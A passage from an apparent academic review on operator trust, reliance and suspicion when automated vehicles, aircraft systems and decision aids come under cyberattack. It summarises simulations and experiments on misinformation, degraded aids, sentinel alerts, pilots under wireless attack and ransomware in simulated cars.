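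The argument from broken assumptions still holds despite these examples, because it requires only that an attack may leave no trace in the operator's usual evidence, a run of normal reports. Attacks may leave traces elsewhere, but to use them operators need evidence unaltered by the attacker and some idea of how often the same signs appear without an attack.

### Keeping a degraded system or abandoning a sound one

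An attack can do harm by leading the operator either to keep relying on a system it has degraded or to abandon a sound one. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, point out that an attacker who can disrupt a system only briefly may be satisfied with either result.

Abandoning the system can cost more. Suppose an intact vehicle completes 95% of stages, the operator completes 80% by remote steering, and an attack reduces the vehicle to 50% for 20 stages. An operator who relies on the vehicle throughout the attack loses six stages compared with steering by hand:

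20 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 6

An operator who steers by hand during the attack avoids that loss. But if they keep doing so for the next 200 stages, when the vehicle is sound again, they lose 30:

200 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 30

The comparison would change if a failed stage during the attack could destroy the vehicle or injure someone. The comparison also assumes that the operator could know when the attack was over, which they might have good reason to doubt after a replay attack.

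The early version of Stuxnet monitored the centrifuges closely and seems to have stopped before it caused a catastrophe. Langner infers that the designers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's control systems seem beyond its engineers' understanding. In a comment on press reports about the operation, he also agreed that it had an element of psychological warfare. If he is right, unexplained failures helped the attackers partly by giving engineers reason to doubt equipment that worked.

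*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) simulates both harms among drivers. An attacker makes routes through ten important roads look quicker than they are. Drivers compare the guidance with their actual travel times each day, and their trust follows a version of the Beta model in which old evidence gradually fades. Trust falls only when the average error exceeds a tolerance of six minutes. The table shows the average increase in total travel time during a 50-day attack on a simplified network based on Sioux Falls.

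| Amount by which guidance understates travel time | Increase if trust stays fixed | Increase if trust responds |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| **70%** | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| **100%** | 65.3% | 5.6% |

At 30%, the errors stayed within the drivers' tolerance, so they kept following the false guidance. At 70%, they lost trust in it, which reduced the harm by about 91%. The weakest attack therefore did the most harm when drivers could lose trust in the guidance. Averages understate the danger of the strongest attack, because travel time peaked at about 54% above normal before trust collapsed.

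After the attack, traffic returned to normal 77 days before trust recovered, and in the meantime drivers gave too little weight to guidance that was accurate again. Ka and Ukkusuri chose illustrative values for the drivers' behaviour instead of estimating them from real drivers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The drivers in the model also learn their true travel times every day, whereas an operator who sees only replayed readings has no comparable information and might keep relying on the system however large the error became.

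### Attacks on transparency cues

A *transparency cue* is information on a display meant to show how reliable the automation is at that moment, such as the age of the data behind a recommendation. Designers add these cues to help operators decide when to rely on the system. Lebiere and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate them. An attacker might remove a cue, or make the automation fail while the cue still indicates that it is reliable.

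To explore these attacks, they simulated people searching aerial images for a target. Before each search, the person chose one of two sources for an arrow meant to point towards the target. An automated aid gave the arrow at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a human "Commander" took five seconds but was always right.

The display showed the age of the aid's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The aid failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor, so only someone who saw both cues could predict every failure.

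The simulated operators used a model of memory that Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues had built in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (2020). It stores each experience as the cues on display, the choice made and the outcome. How easily a memory comes to mind depends on its *activation*:

activation = log(Σ *t*^−0.5) + random noise

Here *t* is the time since each occurrence of the experience, and the sum covers all occurrences. An occurrence 100 time units ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one from 1 unit ago. Frequent and recent experiences therefore count most. The model gives extra weight to memories with similar cues, combines them into an expected search time for each source, and selects the quicker source.

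In an earlier experiment, 16 people had done the same task. Their average ratings of the aid's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, depending on which cues they saw, and the model's ratings ranged from 77% to 81%. Both were somewhat above the true 70%. The match is encouraging because Lebiere and colleagues left the model's main settings at their standard values. But Blaha and colleagues had developed the model using data from the same people, so the comparison did not test the model on new people.

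Simulated operators who had learned the task with both cues kept some of the benefit after one was removed. When they chose the Commander, the aid would have failed more often than when operators who had only ever seen one cue chose the Commander. But they also used the aid more. With only the age of the data still displayed, they chose the aid on about 85% of trials, compared with 72% for operators who had never seen the other cue. The aid's accuracy when chosen was close to 77% in both groups, so on about 20% of all trials they chose the aid and it failed, compared with 17% for operators who had never seen the other cue.

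The researchers then disrupted the aid. In one version, they made it fail 10% of the times it would have been right, spread at random over the session. In others, it failed 30% of those times, but only in the first or middle third of the session. Each version lowered the aid's overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. They also tried improving the aid early on, and degrading the Commander instead of the aid. The table shows how often the simulated operators chose the Commander.

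| Disruption | Age of data shown | Number of sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| **Aid degraded at random** | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| **Aid degraded early** | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| **Aid improved early** | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| **Commander degraded early** | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Disruptions in the middle third had much the same effect as disruptions spread over the session. Lebiere and colleagues conclude that early disruptions did more damage because the simulated operators had not yet built up trust, not because the failures came close together. The damage from early failures may also have lasted because an operator who turns to the Commander gets less new evidence about the aid.

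The simulated operators clearly used the aid less after early disruptions, but it is less clear that they trusted it less. Lebiere and colleagues write that estimates of its reliability fell significantly, yet the averages they list are 81% to 83% after early disruptions and 77% to 81% with no disruption. The averages may be this high after early disruptions because the aid worked normally for the last two thirds of the session and the model gives more weight to recent experiences. If so, early disruption reduced reliance more than it reduced the operators' final belief in the aid.

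Improving the aid early on also led the simulated operators to use it more, mostly on trials when it was going to fail. An attacker who wanted an operator to rely too much on a system could therefore begin by making it work better.

Degrading the Commander increased use of the aid even more, although the simulated operators' ratings of the aid fell by three to eight points. As with trust and self-confidence in Lee and Moray's experiment, the automation became more attractive when the alternative got worse. An attacker could make an operator rely more on a vehicle, without tampering with the vehicle itself, by interfering with the camera the operator uses for remote steering.

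All of these effects of disruption come from simulations, with 20 runs for each condition. No person experienced the disruptions, and Lebiere and colleagues offer the results as predictions to test. In the task, a false arrow disappeared when the person reached the place it pointed to, so anyone who followed the aid into a failure found out within seconds. The results may help us understand attacks that cause visible failures, but they are little help with replay, where the operator sees none. The model also treats every failure as just another bad experience, whereas a person might start to wonder whether someone was causing the failures and then respond quite differently.

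## Suspicion as a state distinct from distrust

When a vehicle turns off its route without a command, its operator may not know whether the cause is a worn steering joint, a software error or an intruder. Until they find out, they can't trust the vehicle as before, but they have no good reason to give up on it. Psychologists call this state *suspicion*. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) found many articles on trust and distrust in automation but few on suspicion, so they defined it using research from other fields, including communication, marketing and neurology.

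In their definition, a person is suspicious when three things occur at the same time:

- *uncertainty* about what is happening
- *perceived malintent*, the thought that someone may mean harm
- *cognitive activity*, such as thinking of other explanations for something that doesn't fit.

An operator can be suspicious of a machine without believing that it has intentions. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that the operator may suspect the technology's developer, someone in the organisation that uses it, or a hacker.

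An operator looking for a worn joint is uncertain and thinking hard, but they are only troubleshooting, because they don't think anyone meant harm. An operator who knows an intruder is steering, and wants to learn how the intruder got in, is investigating an attack. They are no longer suspicious in this sense because they already know that someone meant harm.

### Distrust, low trust, vigilance and paranoia

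The same definition separates suspicion from several states that can look like it from outside.

| State | Unsure what is happening? | Perceives possible malice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicion** | Yes | Yes | The vehicle makes an unplanned turn, and the operator wonders about an intruder and checks the command log |
| **Distrust** | No | Sometimes | The operator has decided that the vehicle's maker hides faults, and refuses to use it |
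| **Low trust** | Sometimes | No | The vehicle often gets stuck on slopes, so the operator steers it up them by hand |
| **Vigilance** | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | On a first shift, the operator watches every turn although nothing looks wrong |
| **Paranoia** | No | Yes, with certainty | One position report arrives late, and the operator is sure an intruder sent it, whatever the radio engineer says |

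Suspicion and distrust differ mainly in whether the operator has reached a conclusion. A suspicious operator suspends judgement while gathering evidence, so a good explanation for the agent's behaviour may be enough to restore their trust, whereas a distrustful operator may never look for an explanation.

Bobko and colleagues concluded that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. Although distrust is a settled state and suspicion an unsettled one, an operator who distrusts a software supplier may well wonder what its latest update really does.

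Calhoun and colleagues describe trust as the absence of uncertainty, whereas in Lee and See's definition trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain. The two are compatible if the uncertainty concerns different things. For example, an operator can be unsure whether a vehicle will get up a hill but have no doubt about who controls it.

Paranoia is the hardest of these states to separate from suspicion in practice. Two of the researchers whose work Calhoun and colleagues describe, Odle-Dusseau and Bobko, wrote a questionnaire called the Suspicion Propensity Index to measure how readily a person becomes suspicious. It presents 11 everyday situations, and people rate how accurately each of four responses describes them. In one situation, their computer runs slowly during a search:

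- carrying on with the search counts as trust
- trying to think of reasons counts as uncertainty and cognitive activity
- worrying that someone is trying to hack the computer counts as uncertainty and perceived malintent
- being certain that something is very wrong, and shutting the computer down at once, counts as paranoia.

The last response doesn't mention malice, and someone with a failing hard disk might sensibly choose it. Among more than 500 students, those who scored higher on the index also tended to score higher on paranoia. The two could still be different traits, but the index doesn't separate them clearly.

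### How suspicion develops

Bobko and colleagues proposed a three-stage model that starts with a cue, such as a system behaving unexpectedly or leaving out information. The person's characteristics then filter the cue. A very trusting person may dismiss it, while someone who enjoys thinking through problems may make more of it. If the cue gets through, the person may enter the state of suspicion, with all three components at once.

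*Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time* (Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann, 2023) tested parts of this model in two experiments with virtual teams. Participants became more suspicious when something differed from what they expected. Their suspicion also depended on how impulsive they were and whether their goal was social or performance-related. Introducing suspicious cues and then removing them produced a contrast effect over time. An operator may therefore respond differently to a vehicle that has started behaving normally again than to one that has always behaved normally.

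Suspicion may also fade by itself. Calhoun and colleagues describe a study of 370 participants in which, according to preliminary findings, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. The researcher expected a fall because suspicion takes too much mental effort to keep up for long. People might also become less suspicious because they have reached a conclusion. If effort is the reason, an attacker could cause one odd event and wait for the operator to tire of investigating it.

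Other people can increase suspicion too. In another of these studies, 31 people watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. The viewers were more suspicious after discussing the videos in groups, particularly when an accomplice of the researchers had expressed suspicion. The sample was small, but the effects were large. This may be relevant to control rooms, where operators also discuss what they see.

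### The 20-item scale

To measure suspicion at a given moment, Bobko and Odle-Dusseau collected questions from earlier research and interviewed five students about times they had become suspicious while using a computer. They tried a first version of the questionnaire on 52 bank employees and revised it. The revised version has 20 statements that people agree or disagree with, and researchers can adapt the wording to the system they are studying.

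Calhoun and colleagues report how well each part of the scale worked in the convoy study described below. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a group of items, and researchers usually want a value of at least 0.70.

| Part of the scale | Items | Example from the general version | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malintent** | 6 | "I felt like I was being taken advantage of" | 0.84 |
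| **Uncertainty** | 5 | "It was clear what was going on" (reverse scored) | 0.76 |
| **Cognitive activity** | 4 | "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual" | 0.65 |
| **General suspicion** | 5 | "I became increasingly suspicious during the event" | 0.83 |
| **All items** | 20 | | 0.92 |

The cognitive activity items fall short of the usual standard, which makes it harder to tell whether something has changed how much people think about alternative explanations.

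The researchers also tested whether the answers grouped into the four components that the theory predicts. A four-component model fitted the answers better than a single-component one, but the fit was marginal. A common index of fit was 0.85, below the usual minimum of 0.90, and a common measure of error was 0.09, above the usual maximum of 0.08. Scores on the four components were also correlated, at 0.57 to 0.78. The scale is therefore better at measuring overall suspicion than at separating its components.

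Some of the items on malintent don't clearly measure it. Four of the six are reverse scored, so disagreeing with statements such as "I had confidence in the integrity of the whole process" raises a person's score. Someone who thought a system was merely badly made might disagree just as strongly as someone who thought a hacker controlled it.

The overall score also departs from the definition, because it averages the 20 items when suspicion requires all three components together. Suppose one operator scores 4 out of 7 on every part. Another scores 6 on uncertainty and cognitive activity, 4 on general suspicion and only 1 on malintent:

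(6 × 1 + 5 × 6 + 4 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 20 = 4

Both have the same overall score, but the second sees no malice at all and so is not suspicious under the definition.

### The convoy study

Calhoun and colleagues tested whether people can be too busy to be suspicious. In their experiment, 261 psychology students chose routes for a simulated military convoy. In each trial, the students saw a map with three possible routes, the sites of earlier roadside bombs and areas of recent hostile activity. They also saw figures for each route, such as its length and traffic. An automated adviser recommended a route, the student chose one, and feedback rated the choice as "best", "pass" or "fail". During training, all the students heard that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser.

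Each student completed two practice trials and six test trials. The adviser recommended the best route every time for some students and the worst every time for others. For the rest, it recommended the best, middle and worst routes twice each. The researchers also varied mental load. Some students had no time limit and no extra work, some had either a 15-second limit or fuel calculations to do by hand, and some had both. Each student filled in the suspicion scale only once, because the researchers worried that asking about suspicion repeatedly would cause it.

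Students who received consistently bad advice were generally the most suspicious, followed by those who received mixed advice and then those who received good advice. The researchers had expected mixed advice to raise suspicion most, because it is the hardest to predict. Greater mental load lowered suspicion. The table shows how much of the variation in each score advice quality and mental load accounted for.

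| Score | Quality of advice | Mental load |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall suspicion** | 5% | 3% |
| **Malintent** | 11% | Not significant |
| **Uncertainty** | 4% | Not significant |
| **Cognitive activity** | Not significant | 3% |
| **General suspicion** | Not significant | 2% |

(The study's discussion states that load also lowered perceived malintent, but its results don't support this.)

Calhoun and colleagues conclude that how well a system performs matters more for suspicion than how consistently it performs. Another possibility is that consistently bad advice was better evidence of sabotage. An adviser that was simply broken and chose at random would pick the worst of three routes six times in a row only about once in 729 sessions:

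(1/3)^6 ≈ 0.0014

A random adviser, on the other hand, would tend to give mixed advice. Students who had heard about possible hacking had reason to notice the difference, and advice quality did affect malintent more than anything else. However, the reverse-scored items could have produced the same result if students who received bad advice only thought the adviser was poor.

The experiment was also a weak test of consistency. About a third of the students filled in the scale after only one test trial, too early to know whether the adviser was consistent. And because everyone heard the warning, the study can't show how much bad advice raises suspicion in people who have no reason to expect an attack.

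If the pattern holds for real operators, an attacker would do better to spoil some recommendations than all of them.

The effect of load is small but not negligible. If suspicion fell in equal steps as load increased, average suspicion under the lightest and heaviest loads would differ by just under half a standard deviation. The average student with no extra demands would then have been more suspicious than about two thirds of those under the heaviest load.

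Load reduced the cognitive activity part of students' suspicion but did not detectably change how uncertain they felt or how much malice they perceived. This may be the more important result for busy operators, who may feel that something is wrong with a vehicle without working out what else could explain its behaviour. However, the least reliable part of the scale measured cognitive activity, and students with 15 seconds per trial may have reported less thinking simply because they had less time for it.

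Encouragingly, load did not detectably weaken the effect of bad advice. Students' general tendency to trust others also accounted for a small share (2% to 4%) of the variation in the scores it was related to.

### Officers, a truck and a sentinel

In the convoy study, the system giving the advice was also the one under suspicion. Operators may instead have a *sentinel*, an automated aid that watches another system and alerts them to a suspected cyberattack. Beling, Horowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Security Engineering*, describe sentinels that look for control actions that don't make sense, such as a drone's next waypoint changing without a message to change it, or a car speeding up while its sensor shows it getting closer to the car in front.

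Drone operators at Creech Air Force Base who worked with a sentinel preferred to have a person in the decision process but were not sure how to respond to attacks. They also asked how they would know whether the sentinel itself was under attack. Beling and colleagues had not anticipated these questions and planned larger experiments as a result. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) note in *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* that much research had covered the physical security of such systems but little had covered how operators detect and respond to attacks.

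The main experiment took place at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, where 32 Air Force officers each supervised a remote-controlled truck in eight scenarios. These ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. Only some included a cyberattack, and the sentinel sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion, workload and sense of what was at stake, and how quickly and well they responded.

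In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues report that false alarms caused little trouble, with officers giving a highly desirable response 95.3% of the time. Missed attacks were much harder for the officers, who became more suspicious even without an alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. Of these, 17.2% were less desirable, and the researchers classed another 21.9% as over-reliance on the system.

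These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, which would be the total if 32 officers each responded to two scenarios of each kind. The over-reliance figure is imprecise. Even if all 64 responses were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 33%, and they were probably not independent because the same officers responded more than once.

The difference between false alarms and missed attacks fits the earlier distinction between compliance and reliance. A false alarm prompted the officers to check the truck, and they seem to have dealt well with what they found. When the sentinel missed an attack, they had to decide for themselves that it should have raised an alarm.

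### Why an alert alone did not create suspicion

Suspicion rose when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when there was only an alert. In a dissertation on this research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests that an alert prompts operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious.

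Suspicion combines uncertainty, the perceived possibility of malice, and active thought about what is happening. Suppose the sentinel reports that someone may have changed a truck's route. The alert prompts all three. If the operator finds that the truck is on its planned route and every command came from their own station, they are no longer uncertain, so they are no longer suspicious. If they find a turn that nobody ordered, all three components remain.

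A later questionnaire could also miss brief suspicion caused by an alert. An officer who was suspicious for 20 seconds while checking a false alarm might not report it after finding nothing wrong.

### Why suspicion went with worse performance

In Beling and colleagues' early findings, the officers and sentinel together missed more attacks, raised more false alarms and took longer to respond as the officers' suspicion increased. Gay and colleagues also found a significant negative relationship between suspicion and performance, measured by decision quality and decision time.

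Some of this is easy to explain, because looking for evidence takes time, and slower responses counted as worse performance. (Gay's dissertation reports a *negative* correlation between suspicion and response time, which would mean that suspicious officers were faster. The most likely explanation is that it used a time score on which faster responses scored higher.)

The relationship doesn't show that suspicion caused bad decisions. Missed attacks aroused more suspicion and were more difficult than false alarms, so the difference between the scenarios could have produced the relationship even if suspicion helped. The table below uses the experiment's overall results for both, counting a response as good if it was neither less desirable nor over-reliant. The split between suspicious and unsuspicious officers is invented.

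| Scenario | Good responses when not suspicious | Good responses when suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed attack** | 8 of 16 (50%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| **False alarm** | 45 of 48 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| **Both together** | 53 of 64 (83%) | 47 of 64 (73%) |

In this example, suspicious officers do better in each kind of scenario but worse overall, because most suspicion occurs in the harder kind. A fairer test would compare officers with different levels of suspicion within the same kind of scenario.

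The causation could also run the other way. An officer who can't work out why the truck has turned will take longer and may become more suspicious as a result. To find out whether suspicion itself is harmful, researchers would have to raise it in some officers and not others, while showing them all the same evidence.

### Whether to train suspicion

Gay and colleagues point out that military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them. The study's results are a good argument for changing this, since some officers over-relied on the system during attacks it failed to report.

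Operators may need training even when a sentinel works. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier findings that operators without special preparation could not respond promptly to a detected attack or reliably choose how to recover. They were unfamiliar with cyberattacks and the recovery technology, and did not know how an attacker might react to their actions.

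SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a follow-up project with drone pilots, argues for simulator training. Trainees could see what different attacks look like without risking a real mission. They could also learn to stay appropriately suspicious when there is no alert, and to question recommendations that don't suit the mission. These are expected benefits, according to the project's summary, and people may respond differently in real operations.

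The main argument against such training is that most systems are sound most of the time, so operators would pay for the extra suspicion on every shift. Suppose the sentinel misses an attack on one route in 1,000, and that training halves over-reliance in those cases from 22% to 11%. If the trained operator spends one more minute checking each route, each additional attack they deal with properly costs about 150 hours of checking:

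1,000 minutes / 0.11 ≈ 9,100 minutes

That may be a good bargain for a vehicle that could kill someone, but probably not for one that carries laundry around a hospital.

Simulator practice could also lead trainees to expect attacks far too often. Kim and colleagues planned 12 scenarios for their drone experiment, with an attack in half of them. That proportion is sensible for studying rare events, but operators who trained on it might stop using uncompromised vehicles, and their colleagues might become suspicious too.

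Calhoun and colleagues suggest that directly telling operators to be suspicious could reduce their suspicion by removing the uncertainty it depends on. An operator who takes the instruction to mean that the vehicle is under attack may move straight to distrust.

A better aim is to teach operators how to resolve suspicion. Gay and colleagues want operators to resolve it quickly and reach the best decision, which requires knowing what to check and when to stop checking. If a vehicle makes an unplanned turn, for example, training might cover where to find the command log, who can interpret it and when to stop the vehicle without waiting for an answer. The drone operators at Creech wanted this kind of help when they asked whether they could reach a cyber expert during an incident.

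## Trust and behaviour during and after a cyberattack

Operators are more likely to notice an attack if they know what it could look like. Suppose someone supervising an automated car sees a stop sign with a few odd marks. If they assume the car can read the sign as easily as they can, they have no reason to get ready to brake.

### Expectations about altered signs and lanes

Small changes to an image can make computer-vision software misidentify it, even when a person recognises it easily. Garcia, Chen and colleagues, in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, tested whether people expect this. They made four versions of each of 22 road-sign pictures: the original, one with almost invisible digital noise, one with visible marks and one with its pixels scrambled. For each picture, 166 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they could see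 the sign it showed, and that "current AI technology" would identify it.

Ratings averaged over both questions were 6.16 for the original pictures, 6.16 for those with noise, 6.15 for those with visible marks and 2.54 for the scrambled ones. Participants rated AI slightly below themselves (5.18 against 5.33), and this gap did not differ significantly between versions of the pictures. They seem to have expected AI to fail only where a person would. People make a similar assumption when they judge a machine by its errors on easy tasks.

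Garcia and colleagues took the expected failures from earlier technical papers, including one on an attack that left AI with no correct answers. They did not run a classifier on their own pictures, and such attacks often work better on one system than on another, so it is hard to say how far the participants overestimated AI. But rating the visibly marked signs the same as clean ones would be right only if the marks made no difference. The ratings for the noisy pictures are weaker evidence, because many participants may not have noticed the noise.

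A second survey had more mixed results. Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed 100 American car owners clean and altered pictures of a stop sign and a road. The altered road had a patch that looked like dirt but could make an automated car lose track of its lane. These participants did expect AI to do worse with the altered pictures, but their average ratings of AI stayed above the midpoint of the scale, and they were more confident about the altered road than the stop sign. They may have noticed the changes more because they saw only four pictures, whereas Garcia's participants rated 88 pictures twice.

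Each person then watched an 11-second video. In one, a car overshot the altered stop sign, and in the other, a car on the dirty road veered into an oncoming truck. Participants wanted to take over in both, more so when the car hit the truck, but they did not believe an attack had caused either failure. Some thought of ice or wet patches on the road.

They had noticed that something was wrong but had not perceived malice, so they were not suspicious in the sense defined earlier. The distinction may not matter in the moment, since a driver should steer away from the truck regardless of who put the patch there, but it matters later because a driver who blames ice won't expect the same thing to happen on a dry road in summer.

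### Pilots under attack

Airline pilots have far more training than car owners in dealing with equipment that goes wrong. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, invited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator while wireless attacks interfered with three systems:

- the *traffic collision avoidance system*, which warns of nearby aircraft and can tell the pilots to climb or descend
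- the *ground proximity warning system*, which warns that the aircraft is too close to the ground
- the *instrument landing system*, which guides the aircraft to the runway by radio.

Many wireless systems on aircraft lack standard security mechanisms, so a pilot may have no direct way to tell a false signal from a real one.

All three attacks disrupted the flights. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, pilots abandoned approaches, made avoidance manoeuvres and diverted to other airports. Their workload rose, they came to distrust the systems, and in more than a third of cases they switched off the affected safety system.

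AIN also reported that the pilots' extensive training in handling faults often did not fully prepare them to recognise and manage the attacks. One likely reason is that fault procedures are designed for problems that start inside the aircraft. A pilot who follows them may correctly isolate a system that seems faulty without considering that someone could be sending it false signals.

After the flights, 28 of the 30 pilots (93.3%) thought simulator training for wireless attacks could be valuable. The pilots could judge how unprepared they had felt, but showing that training would improve their decisions would require comparing trained and untrained crews.

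In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and Rostalski (2018) compared pilots whose aircraft came under attack with pilots whose aircraft did not. The pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system, and the attack also affected their eye movements and behaviour. The comparison group makes these findings more convincing, because flying is often demanding even without an attack. However, an ordinary fault might have had the same effects. To tell whether malice mattered, researchers would need to compare an attack with a fault that looked the same from the cockpit.

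The extra workload may also make an attack harder to recognise, since the busier students in the convoy study reported thinking less about what might be going on.

### When to switch off a safety system

Switching off a collision warning in flight sounds reckless, but obeying false warnings is also risky. Suppose a pilot expects five more false alerts before landing, and each unnecessary manoeuvre has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Without the system, the risk of a collision rises by one in a million per flight. The added risk is then:

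- 50 in a million if the pilot leaves the system on and obeys every alert
- 1 in a million if the pilot switches it off for the rest of the flight
- 100 in a million if the crew, or those who take over the aircraft, leave it off for 100 flights.

With these invented figures, the pilot is right to switch off the system, but leaving it off would be the same mistake an operator makes by steering by hand long after an attack is over.

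The calculation assumes that the pilot knows the alerts are false. If a ground warning sounds in cloud, even a 1% chance that it is real should be enough to make the pilot climb. Climbing uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, whereas ignoring a real warning could kill everyone on board. If the warning sounds at the same point on a second approach, and the crew can see the runway and confirm their height on another instrument, they have much better reason to ignore it. A pilot could reasonably obey the first warning and switch off the system before a third approach. The overall proportion of pilots who switch it off therefore doesn't show how many made a good decision.

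Pilots also have options between following a system's instructions and switching it off. They can usually set a collision avoidance system to show nearby aircraft without issuing instructions to climb or descend. This removes the instructions that cause unnecessary manoeuvres and keeps some of the information, but an attacker may still be able to put false aircraft on the display.

The cause affects how long the system should stay off. If a sensor is broken, the crew should not rely on the system until an engineer has repaired it. If the cause is an attacker's transmitter on the ground near one airport, the system may work normally 50 miles away. A pilot who mistakes an attack for a fault might therefore fly the rest of the route without protection that was available. The opposite mistake might lead a pilot to switch a broken system back on, so it would be sensible to check the system against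 other instruments first.

### A silent failure and a ransom demand

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) studied drivers who could choose to do nothing, whereas pilots had to respond to a warning to climb. The study recruited 38 people, 37 of whom finished, to use a simulated car that could steer, control its speed and overtake on a motorway by itself. The researchers told participants that they were responsible if the system failed. Participants could take over whenever they wanted, but the car never prompted them to. While it drove, they did a word-search puzzle on a clipboard.

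Each person took three 12-minute drives in varying order. On one drive, nothing went wrong. On another, the turn signals did not appear on the car's displays as it overtook, and nothing drew attention to this. On the remaining drive, a message from *ransomware*, malicious software that locks data and demands payment, appeared on the central touchscreen as the car overtook. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. Neither failure affected how the car drove.

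| | Silent failure | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| **Drivers who took over** | 6 of 32 | 9 of 33 |
| **Average time driving by hand in the next minute, if they took over** | 19 seconds | 32 seconds |
| **Drivers who went back to the puzzle** | 32 | 24 |

(The simulator failed to record some of the drives.)

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Nobody took over on the drive without a failure, and most people left the car in control even with a ransom demand on the screen.

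Only one of the six drivers who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing turn signals. Nervousness about overtaking probably doesn't explain the other five takeovers, because the car also overtook on the drive without a failure and nobody took over then. If each of the six takeovers had been equally likely to happen on either drive, the chance of all six falling on the silent-failure drive would have been 1 in 64. Some drivers may have sensed that something was missing without being able to say what it was.

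Payre and colleagues' questionnaires give little support for their conclusion that the failures reduced trust. Average ratings did not differ significantly between the three drives, or between the start and end of the study. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't, but they may have trusted the car less all along.

The stronger evidence is that fewer people went back to the puzzle after the ransomware. The researchers suggest using such behaviour to measure trust when a car makes no request to take over. This is useful because drivers looking at a clipboard are clearly relying on the car. However, a driver could have ignored the puzzle because they were reading the ransom demand. To separate distrust from distraction, researchers would need to know whether the driver was looking at the road or the touchscreen.

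One driver took over after the ransomware appeared and crashed about four seconds later. The car had been driving normally, so in this case the driver's response was more dangerous than the attack itself. One crash isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows why a warning that only alarms drivers may do harm.

The drivers' comments partly explain their hesitation. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) analysed what the same drivers wrote after the ransomware drive. Some took the message for spam or a display fault. Others realised it was an attack but could not tell whether it affected only the touchscreen or also the software that drove the car. Some were unsure whether they could regain control.

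The participants worried more about their safety than their data, which was reasonable given that they were in a car on a motorway. One considered the attack the carmaker's problem. Another avoided tapping a link because they thought tapping links was how people get hacked.

These drivers needed to know how far the intruder had got. If the touchscreen and the driving software were fully separate, the best response might have been to watch the road and let the car drive. If they were connected, drivers had good reason to take over as soon as it was safe, and perhaps to leave the motorway. The message couldn't help them decide, because an intruder could display the same demand in either case.

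### More dangerous or more noticeable

The car drove equally well on every drive, so the ransomware did not make the experiment more dangerous. If the outside lights had also failed, the car would have changed lanes without signalling, which in real traffic could be a greater immediate hazard than the ransomware. Drivers who stopped the puzzle only for the ransomware were therefore not simply responding to the danger.

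The ransomware covered part of the touchscreen and used the driver's name, so it was much more noticeable than the silent failure, in which a signal did not appear. A missing signal also suggests only a fault, while a ransom demand shows that someone malicious has got into at least one of the car's computers. Drivers who reacted more strongly to the ransomware could have been responding to this information.

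A fairer comparison would add an equally prominent message about an ordinary display fault. If drivers abandoned the puzzle as often after that message as after the ransomware message, the interruption would probably explain their reaction. The apparent malice would be the better explanation if they abandoned it more often after the ransomware message.

Another experiment used a silent attack that passengers had a better chance of noticing. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) seated 50 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless taxi. Each person took one uneventful ride, one on which the taxi changed its route without permission or notice, and one on which the tablet froze and demanded payment to continue. They gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each ride.

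| | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| **Perceived safety** | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| **Perceived risk** | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| **Confidence in privacy** | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| **Intention to use the service** | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks significantly affected all five ratings. Trust and perceived risk did not differ significantly between the attacks, but passengers felt less safe with the ransomware. (The paper gives two different test results for the overall effect on trust, but both are highly significant.)

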